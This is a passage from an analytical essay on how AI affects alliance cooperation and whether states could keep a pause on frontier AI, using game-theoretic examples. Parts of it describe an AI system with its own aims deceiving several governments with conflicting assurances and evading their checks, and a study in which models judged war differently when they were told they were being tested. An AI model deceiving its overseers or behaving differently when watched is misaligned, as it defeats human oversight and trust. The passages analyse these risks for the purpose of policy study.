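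It is well documented that convincing fakes have become cheap to produce and that governments use AI to make propaganda that sets their rivals against one another. It is also documented that diplomats and soldiers consult AI systems. The advice they get could make allies trust each other less without anyone intending it, but this is still conjecture. So is the idea that an AI system with aims of its own might deal with governments separately to stop them acting together.

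### How a separate offer changes each state's choice

In the first year of our opening example, A, B and C each gained 4 if all three helped contain the rival. If C alone stopped, it would get 2 from the others' efforts plus whatever the rival gave it, so C leaves if it values the rival's offer at more than 2. Suppose the rival offers something worth 3. If C thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the rival will deliver, the offer is worth 1.2 and C stays. At 80 percent, it is worth 2.4 and C leaves.

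The earlier tables assumed that B always contributes to containment, but once C leaves, both A and B have a reason to stop. If only the two of them contain the rival, each gives up 3 to gain 2. The rival can therefore break up the whole arrangement by winning over one member.

Offers too small to win over a state that trusts its partners can still lead a doubtful one to leave. Suppose B keeps paying, and the rival privately offers A and C 1.5 each to leave, which both believe they would get. Each would still refuse if it were certain the other would pay, because staying brings 4 and leaving brings 3.5. But the offer makes leaving safer for a state with doubts. Without the offer, C pays if it thinks A is more than 33 percent likely to pay. With the offer, that threshold rises to 83 percent. If a forged recording cut C's confidence in A from 90 to 80 percent, C would keep paying without the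 offer and stop paying with it.

AI could help a rival work out which concession each government wants most and prepare many offers at once. But it can't make the rival keep its word, and doubt about that was a major reason Russia's Provisional Government refused a separate peace in 1917. Negotiators already use AI to prepare. APN, a Russian news site, quotes the presidential envoy Kirill Dmitriev as saying in November 2026 that one can ask an AI system to draft a diplomatic agreement, then ask how to make it better reflect Russia's position. This is ordinary preparation and isn't evidence of an attempt to split a coalition. However, governments keep separate offers secret, so we might not know if AI had already helped with one.

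### Persuading an ally's voters

A rival can also try to persuade the voters who would punish a leader for abandoning an ally. In an earlier example, C gained 3 and lost 5 by helping its ally, so a penalty of 2 for breaking its promise was just enough to make it help. Suppose the penalty is proportional to the number of voters who would object. If propaganda changed the minds of a tenth of them, the penalty would fall to 1.8 and C would stay out. The rival could use a different argument in each country, such as the price of energy in one and an old massacre in another.

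Language models can be very persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments that tested seven models with 19,145 people. In the first, some participants talked to a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state tuition at state colleges. Others watched a 30-to-60-second video that made the same case, or a video unrelated to politics. The chatbots raised support by about 20 percentage points and the political video by about 14. Chatbots that argued against a higher minimum wage moved opinion by about 14 points, compared with an estimated 6 for a campaign advertisement in an earlier study. The chatbots never refused to argue the side they were given.

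Some of the advantage may come from the extra time and attention a conversation takes. The typical chatbot wrote about 600 words over seven turns. Chen and colleagues measured opinions immediately afterwards, so the effect may have faded within days. They tested domestic issues, and voters may respond differently when the question is whether to defend an ally.

### Influence operations against allies

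Most known operations spread posts, videos and articles instead of holding long conversations. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), detected 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025. Of these, 147 involved AI, up from 41 the year before. The service doesn't monitor every region or language, and it attributed only 35 percent of the 540 incidents to a particular state, either Russia or China. It also judged that much of the AI-generated material was low quality and had little impact.

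Some campaigns have targeted relations between particular partners. In July 2026, Polish fact-checkers found AI-generated videos in which supposed Polish soldiers accused Ukrainians of ingratitude and brought up wartime massacres of Poles, according to Harper's *AI-generated 'Polish soldiers' part of coordinated anti-Ukraine disinformation campaign, fact-checkers warn* (2026). In late 2025, videos of AI-generated young women had urged Poles to leave the European Union. tportal's *Nasljednici Wagnerove 'tvornice trolova' sada koriste novu tehnologiju za sijanje kaosa* reports that Polish authorities blamed Russia and that TikTok removed the videos.

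Forgers have also attributed invented insults to allied politicians. The Insider's *Pro-Kremlin Matryoshka bot network spreads fakes about purported European conflict* describes fake news videos in which Baltic politicians quarrelled with France, Poland and EU officials. One video drew on a real dispute, in which Poland's president stripped Ukraine's president of a state honour for naming a military unit after the insurgent army behind the wartime massacres. The Insider's account doesn't mention AI, and forgers could have made such videos without it. If support for Ukraine fell in Poland afterwards, it would be hard to separate the effect of the fakes from that of the dispute.

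In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation that seems to have been more successful. The operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees seem not to have known whom they worked for. They also used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for recordings. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* cites OpenAI's finding that the operation added to public tension between Ukraine and Poland in one case. OpenAI placed the operation in the fifth of six categories of impact, higher than any it had previously disrupted.

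How much AI contributed is less clear. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports, and Antoniuk (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre's human employees produced much of its published research. OpenAI couldn't confirm everything the operators said they had achieved. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, they had even asked OpenAI's models to find incidents they could take credit for.

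Chinese attempts to turn allies against the United States seem to have achieved much less. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that generated posts accusing America of backstabbing its allies. The posts were in English, Italian, Japanese and the form of Chinese used in Taiwan, but most of those OpenAI found drew little or no response. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The plan included stirring up anger over American tariffs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused and that the campaign apparently went ahead without it, but the campaign's YouTube videos had single-digit views.

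Other operations reach far more people. NewsGuard (2026) counted 34 false claims about France and Germany that Storm-1516, a Russian operation, had spread since January 2025. The claims had 274 million views on X. Yet the EEAS thought the same operation's AI videos had little impact, because ordinary viewers could easily tell they were fake. Both could be right, since a view may last only a second or come from a fake account. These counts also don't show whether support for an ally fell.

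These operations also differ from Valasek's first scenario because they mostly try to influence the public. He worried about forgeries that would make allied governments doubt intelligence from one another. Unlike most voters, officials can check a suspicious recording with the ally concerned.

### Advisers that make allies trust each other less

AI advisers have spread quickly through the American government. The State Department's chatbot, StateChat, has more than 62,000 users in 98 percent of American diplomatic posts, and the department plans agents that would help diplomats draft cables without being asked, according to IBTimes UK's *US State Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook*. The Pentagon offers its staff versions of Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

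If A and C use different AI models, they might get different estimates of how likely the rival is to attack. If A's estimate is 70 percent and C's is 40, A may think C is making excuses to avoid paying, while C may think A is exaggerating to get more help. Payne suggests that the course of a crisis could depend on which systems each side uses.

States that use the same model in different languages might also get different answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini judge 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. Scores could range from −100 (most favourable to Ukraine) to 100 (most favourable to Russia), and averaged −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. The models leaned toward Ukraine in every language. Among 41 donor countries, those whose official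 languages produced more pro-Ukrainian answers tended to give Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies.

Chupilkin suggested that wartime propaganda may have entered the models' training data, but did not trace it there. Ordinary differences of opinion between countries could produce the same pattern. The study also didn't test whether the answers changed anyone's mind, and officials have many other sources of information. Allies could reduce the problem by asking important questions in several languages and comparing the answers.

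An AI adviser may seem much less willing to start a war when a ministry tests it beforehand than it would be in a crisis. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) gave 20 models a cue that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they behave as people want them to. Their average score for willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3. Every model's score fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's went from 26.8 to almost zero.

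The harm from bad advice depends on whether officials follow it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment with 236 West Point cadets, notes that little behavioural research has examined automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily) in the military. At least some diplomats do check AI answers, since some StateChat users complained that checking took longer than doing the work themselves.

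AI could divide allies by speeding up decisions, even if its advice is good. Suppose state A needs two days to consult its allies, B and C. If AI lets A's staff prepare a response in six hours, and they expect their rival to move as fast, A may decide that waiting is too dangerous. B and C would then have to choose between entering a war they had no say in and abandoning A. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) argues that military AI leaves more room for human error and miscalculation but creates no new kinds of vulnerability. Allies sometimes fail to consult each other even when they have time, as when the United States attacked Iran.

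If two governments let their AI agents deal with each other directly, the agents' interactions could also produce mistakes that neither government could correct alone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for organisations that deploy agents in shared environments. It doesn't examine alliances, so applying its argument to states is speculative.

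### Depending on an ally's AI

The clearest recent strain between allies over AI was about access. On 12 June 2026 the American government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, citing national security, and the company suspended both models worldwide. The government lifted the ban within weeks. European lawmakers said the episode showed that Washington could switch off technology they relied on. In July Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back on American tech*.

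For an ally, losing access to AI in a crisis would be a form of abandonment. The more its army and ministries depend on a foreign system, the more it would lose, and the more the supplier's government could demand in other disputes. An ally could protect itself by using several suppliers or building its own system. But either option might be expensive, and allies with different systems would be more likely to receive conflicting advice.

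Even the United States has found it awkward to change AI suppliers. After President Trump ordered agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's tools, the State Department switched its chatbot, StateChat, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4.1. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reports that after the switch, the chatbot's data ended in May 2024 instead of June 2025. Unless users gave it newer documents, it would have had no information on who won the November 2024 presidential election.

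### An AI system with its own aims

Nobody has documented an AI system dividing governments for its own purposes. To do so, a system would need aims that lasted from one conversation to the next, private contact with several governments, and something those governments wanted.

If governments would all be safer restricting such a system, but each would gain by giving it more freedom in return for its help, they would face a prisoner's dilemma. In an earlier example, cheating while the other side cooperated was worth 5, joint cooperation 3 and joint cheating 1, and states cooperated if their discount factor was at least 0.5. If the system's private offers raised the 5 to 9, the threshold would rise to 0.75. A government with a discount factor of 0.7 would then drop restrictions it would otherwise have kept.

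An AI system trying to divide states might have advantages that a foreign government lacks. If it advised several governments, it could learn what each wanted and feared. It could also hand over something valuable at once, such as a scientific discovery, so a government wouldn't have to trust its promises. It could give each government a different account of what the others were doing, and faster decisions would leave them less time to compare these accounts. If the governments all depended on the same AI supplier, they would have no independent system to check its claims against.

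If an AI system tried to divide governments, they could compare what it had told each of them, and whoever controlled its computers might be able to shut it down. The governments would also face a commitment problem, because a system that needed their help today might have no reason to keep its promises once it had grown stronger. A government that foresaw this would be wary of the system's offers.

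The closest experiment used the board game Diplomacy, in which players make and break alliances. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) set up a game in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy. The AI model playing Turkey had one round of negotiations to improve relations with them, using methods that ranged from reasoned argument and apology to lying. The researchers chose Turkey's aim and methods, and a small language model played all the other powers. The experiment can therefore show how well one model persuades another, but not whether a model would try to divide real governments without being told to.

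### How AI could help states cooperate

AI that helps a rival discover what C wants could also help A and B find terms that C would keep. In Fearon's example, two states took a year on average to agree because the better version of a pact was worth 1 more per year than the worse one. If their negotiators found two versions that differed by only 0.5 per year, the average wait would fall to just under six months under his formula.

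Governments already use AI to model negotiations and look for compromises, according to Mint's *Singapore’s top diplomat has been talking about the uses of AI*. In late 2020 the United Nations consulted thousands of Libyans about the peace process through Remesh, a platform that collects and analyses opinions. It worked on basic mobile phones and in local dialects, so it could reach people ordinary consultations might have missed.

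Small states may benefit most from AI. Mohan suggests in *AI is changing national security bureaucracy* that five diplomats with a good AI system might match the analysis and drafting of a mission of fifty. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has built an AI assistant that stores and searches his material. A small ally that can work through a complicated treaty by itself has less reason to fear that a larger ally has hidden something in it.

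AI could also monitor compliance by sorting through satellite images and trade records faster than human analysts can. In the earlier table, catching a cheat after six months instead of a year cut the discount factor needed for cooperation from 0.75 to 0.56. The gain would be smaller if AI also produced more false accusations, and it would disappear if the other states did nothing about the cheating AI found.

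Governments can limit the damage from forgeries by exposing them quickly. According to the Odessa Journal, France's foreign ministry stopped the spread of a false map by pointing out its spelling mistakes and lack of official markings. Taiwan publishes its own material within two hours of detecting a foreign operation. The Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025) calls for compulsory watermarks on AI-generated content in the United States and an international code of conduct. Watermarks would help identify content from honest users and mainstream tools, but a hostile government could use a model that doesn't add them.

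Better communication would help most in a stag hunt, where the obstacle is mistrust, and much less in a prisoner's dilemma. With AI translation and drafting, state A could explain a troop movement to state C within minutes, before C heard a false version of it. Simulated states fought less when they could send messages, though most of the drop in fighting came before they had read any.

Attempts to divide an alliance may strengthen it, as China's pressure on Australia did. Allies that catch a rival faking statements by their leaders have a new reason to work together against it. If several governments discovered that an AI system was playing them off against one another, they would have a common threat. They might still disagree about how serious it was, especially if one of them benefited far more from the system than the others.

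### What would count as evidence

The case that AI divides allies would be much stronger if a government withheld help after seeing a forgery and its records later showed that officials had believed it. Researchers could also repeat Chen and colleagues' experiment with arguments against defending an ally, then question people again months later to see whether persuasion on that issue lasts. To test AI advisers, they could give officials from two allied countries the same hypothetical crisis, with and without AI advice in their own languages, and see whether the advice pushed their decisions further apart.

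The opposing case would gain support if voters became more willing to help an ally after learning that a rival had tried to turn them against it, or if negotiators who used AI reached agreements sooner and their governments kept those agreements. It would also help to know whether monitors using AI catch more real violations without making more false accusations.

If an AI system were pursuing its own aims, investigators might find that it had given several governments conflicting assurances that served a purpose none of its developers or users had set. Governments could look for this by regularly comparing what the system tells each of them. Finding no conflicts would be only weak reassurance if the system could tell when they were checking.

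## Whether states could keep an agreement to limit AI

A pause on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, would combine several problems that have broken other agreements. States would have to forgo valuable systems for years while trusting that their rivals were not secretly building them. A state that broke the agreement might also gain a decisive lead before anyone could respond. No such agreement exists, so the evidence comes from draft treaties, mathematical models and a few much weaker promises.

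### Two plans for a pause

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues fear that such a system would escape human control and cause human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and either could veto its technical body's decisions.

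The treaty would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times that many. Training runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

To enforce these limits, members would find existing AI chips through sales records, power use, whistleblowers and spying, and would track new chips from the factory onward. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. By our arithmetic, 16 H100s running at full speed would take two years to reach the upper limit.

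Counting chips would not be enough, because better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. After four years, the same 16 chips could do in nine days what had taken them two years. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general AI systems more capable. Members would check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence.

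States outside the treaty would get no AI chips. Violators would face sanctions, and members could go further to disrupt a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet want such a treaty, so they propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The full halt might last for decades.

In July 2026 a group of forecasters, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario built around a deal between the United States and China called Plan A. They present the deal as a recommendation, not a prediction. The two countries would control the supply of new chips and move existing ones to data centres that both could audit, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose writer contributed to the scenario. The forecasters estimate that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and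 that a state would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the rest.

Plan A lets AI advance for longer than the draft treaty does. The two countries would gradually raise a shared limit on capability, then pause in 2035, with AI at the level of top human experts. They would use those systems to work on aligning more powerful AI with what people want, and resume development in 2040. The forecasters want to finish within a decade or two partly because they expect any deal to collapse eventually, as New START did.

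Each country would also be able to shut down or destroy the other's computing power. In the version that Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need regular coded permission from China to keep running. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A contains a lot of detail on how the two could destroy each other's computing power and almost none on how they would make decisions together. They would need a way to do this because they would have to keep renegotiating the shared limit as AI improved.

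### Why the time to respond shrinks

A pause could become harder to keep even if both sides complied. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first the follower gets 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader's work. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn as it catches up, so closing the six-month gap takes 12 months.

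Now suppose both countries pause. The gap in capability stays the same, but both keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. The later the follower starts cheating, the more computing power it has to do so. It reaches the leader's frozen level in 8.61 months if it starts in month 12, but in only 5.74 if it starts in month 24. That time is the leader's response window, in which it must discover the breach and restart its own programme before the follower overtakes it. Because the window shrinks as the pause goes on, power can shift towards the follower without any visible change in who is ahead.

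The countries also have to be willing to pay for monitoring. In Gan's example, each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one cheats while the other keeps pausing, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both would race.

Suppose inspectors detect cheating at an average rate of m times a month. The chance that they miss it throughout a window of w months is e^(−mw). If they catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts and both get 1. Cheating does not pay if:

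3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This requires mw to be at least 0.383, which means a 32 percent chance of catching cheating in time. That is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

Monitoring at level m reduces each country's payoff by 27m. Since each gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The window must therefore last at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or about 6.89 months. After month 18.9, the window is shorter than this.

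| Month of the pause | Response window | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 1.64 | 1 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.30 | 1 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.04 | 1 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.70 | 1 |

In month 24 the countries could still monitor each other well enough to deter cheating, but they would rather race than take on the burden of that monitoring. The date depends heavily on the other inputs.

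| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

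Equal safety research makes the pause less dangerous, so both countries gain more from keeping it. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation doesn't break down in month 31.8. The example assumes a 36-month pause, and after month 31.8 a country that cheated would no longer have time to catch up before the pause ended. If monitoring costs twice as much, the window would have to be 13.8 months, longer than it is even on the first day.

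### What the dates depend on

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration. In the model, survival is worth 1 to each country and control over AI is worth another 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both race. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. The model also assumes that inspectors never make false accusations.

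Two other assumptions favour a long pause. First, the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats, even though the leader's computing power is growing too. If that response time also shrinks, cooperation may last only until month 12.4. Second, the cost of monitoring includes only resources, not the danger that inspectors learn things that would help in an attack.

The model may also make cheating look more tempting than it is, because it assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the model, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of AI first once it restarts. Without that assumption, cheating would not be decisive.

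The result is most fragile when a race is very dangerous. Gan replaced the assumed risks with those the rest of the model produces, in which an immediate race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. The leader would then rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so threatening to restart it does not deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and cooperation can be sustained, but only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Barrett found a similar weakness in environmental treaties, where states will not carry out a punishment that hurts them too much.

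So the model is good evidence that growing computing power is a problem for a pause, though it can't reliably predict any particular date. If neither country added chips, the follower would take as long to catch up late in the pause as at the start. An agreement that capped the number of chips as well as their use could therefore last longer.

Forethought raises a similar concern about Plan A for a different reason. Chips would pile up during a slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, AI could advance much faster than it would have without the deal. Someone who thinks an ordinary race is 99 percent likely to cause extinction has little to lose by taking that risk, but someone who puts the chance at 10 percent may think the deal makes matters worse. Plan A would deal with this risk by making each side able to destroy the other's chips if the deal broke down. One reader of the AI Futures Project's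 announcement preferred to restrict the supply of chips from the start, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years.

### When a state would choose to pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that whether each country gains by racing, whatever its rival does, depends on how bad losing control of AI would be. Critics of a pause often assume that each country does gain. In the paper's model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A safe victory is worth 1. Losing the race safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If a state wins by racing, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its AI, which lowers both states' payoffs by C.

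The model also includes the capability gap between the two states and a measure of technological uncertainty, σ. A state that expects its rival to pause will pause too if:

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

Here q is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. Suppose the states are equal (q = 0.5), the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1). The threshold is then about 1.6, so a state pauses alongside its rival only if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. A second formula gives a threshold of about 8.9 for pausing even if the rival races.

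If C is below 1.6, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If C is above 8.9, each state pauses regardless of what it expects the other to do, which they call Safe Harmony. Between those values, the states are in a stag hunt, which they call Trust.

The fourth case, Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. Suppose C is 3 and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both paused. The leader pauses whatever the other does, because C is above its threshold of about 1.4. The laggard would join a pause only if C were above about 3.6, so it races in the hope of overtaking. Two equal states with the same C could have kept a pause if they trusted each other.

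A large lead therefore hurts cooperation here, while in Gan's model it helps by giving the leader more time to respond. The two results are compatible, because a lead in capability can give the leader that time even though a follower that expects to lose is more willing to cheat. Gan also finds that a pause ends sooner if the leader would gain more than half of the control in a race, because the follower then has less to gain by cooperating.

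A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. If W falls to 0.7, equal states need a C of only about 0.8 to keep a joint pause. Greater uncertainty about the technology can also help, because neither state can be confident that it would win a race.

The argument supports a long moratorium less strongly than its title suggests. In the model, a state that pauses is putting safety first and may still win, whereas neither state would win under a treaty that stopped both for decades. The states also choose only once, so the model doesn't cover cheating two years later.

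Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see C as higher. They cite opinion polls, warnings from scientists and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. These are signs of concern, but they don't show that any government thinks losing control would be bad enough to outweigh the benefits of winning. Governments can also reverse their policies. Their evidence also includes President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

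### How the agreement should end

States may be more willing to accept a pause if they know what would end it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. The treaties mostly provided for members that wanted to leave before then.

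A condition for ending the limits should track the real danger and be easy to verify, but these aims conflict. Everyone can tell when five years have passed, but that is weak evidence that AI has become safe. Experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might not accept their verdict. It would be easier to check whether any AI accidents had occurred, but someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause one.

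Finke recommends limits that last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. A state that wanted to resume the race could therefore block the conditions and refuse an extension. Companies that expected the limits to lapse would also prepare to expand quickly as the end of the five years approached. Both problems resemble how cooperation can unravel when partners know which round is the last.

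Members could also leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months by imagining that a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up. No frontier data centre has yet been built in less than about four months, so members would have time to leave before the outsider finished building. Leaving openly is less dangerous than cheating secretly because it warns the other members, although they stay bound by the limits unless they give notice too.

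### Algorithms, outsiders and forgone benefits

Cheating through better algorithms may be the hardest problem, because inspectors can count chips but have no similar way to measure progress in algorithms. Scher and colleagues argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research, so governments could keep track of them. Tracking them would work less well if AI systems did more of the research.

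A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that Plan A would still let researchers discover and publish an algorithm that made superintelligence possible on modest hardware, and wanted to limit what researchers could share. One of the scenario's authors replied that Plan A does try to slow such progress, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Another reader pointed out that if American and Chinese officials watched each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of an efficient algorithm, and either could run it in secret. Restrictions on publishing might keep the algorithm from other countries, but the United States and China, the two countries most able to use it, would still be tempted to do so.

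States outside the agreement are another problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. In Barrett's model, outsiders only enjoy the benefits of the members' efforts, but with AI a single outsider could destroy those benefits.

Members would have an advantage that members of climate treaties lack, though. Only a few companies design and make advanced AI chips, so members could deny them to countries that refused to join, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members. That would give outsiders a reason to join and make it harder for them to catch up. Denying chips would work less well against a country that already had many, and each member might want someone else to take the risk of stopping that country.

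The agreement would also delay any benefits of more capable AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but would let people keep using existing systems and build specialised ones, such as those for self-driving cars. Plan A predicts very fast economic growth even with its limits, since it would allow AI as capable as the best human experts. Astral Codex Ten adds that waiting too long could leave the world exposed to other dangers that AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

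These replies may persuade someone who thinks superintelligence is likely to be catastrophic. A government that doubts this would see the forgone benefits as a loss every year. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the more a state loses each year by complying, the more it must care about the future to keep the agreement.

### What governments have agreed to so far

Existing promises are much shallower. On 9 November 2026, governments and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI endorsed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), signatories promised a common framework for testing advanced models, a public collection of non-sensitive results, and better warnings about serious incidents. Developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their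 models and to build ways to shut them down.

Neither the United States nor China signed, although the American Treasury secretary attended the meeting. The French communiqué gives no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes. The Call also sets no limit on how capable a model may be or how much computing power a company may use to train it.

The Call is probably shallow even in the areas it covers, since companies already had safety policies. Shared test results and incident reports would still help if governments later negotiated limits, and they resemble the early stage that Scher and colleagues propose. But even if every signatory complied with the Call, that would be weak evidence that any of them would keep to a pause.

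Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* describes international regulation as unrealistic while the United States and China compete for the lead in AI. Guterres is about to leave office, so his successor would have to pursue the plan.

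In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). These may help governments agree about the danger, which could make a stag hunt easier to solve, but they don't restrict anyone's AI. Nobody can measure the depth of Guterres's proposal until governments settle its terms.

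Shallow agreements can lead to deeper ones. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer committed states to research without binding them to cut emissions, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. Finke thinks starting with a shallow agreement would be too slow for AI, which is advancing much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. Finke would instead set limits first and keep them in place while governments work out when to lift them.
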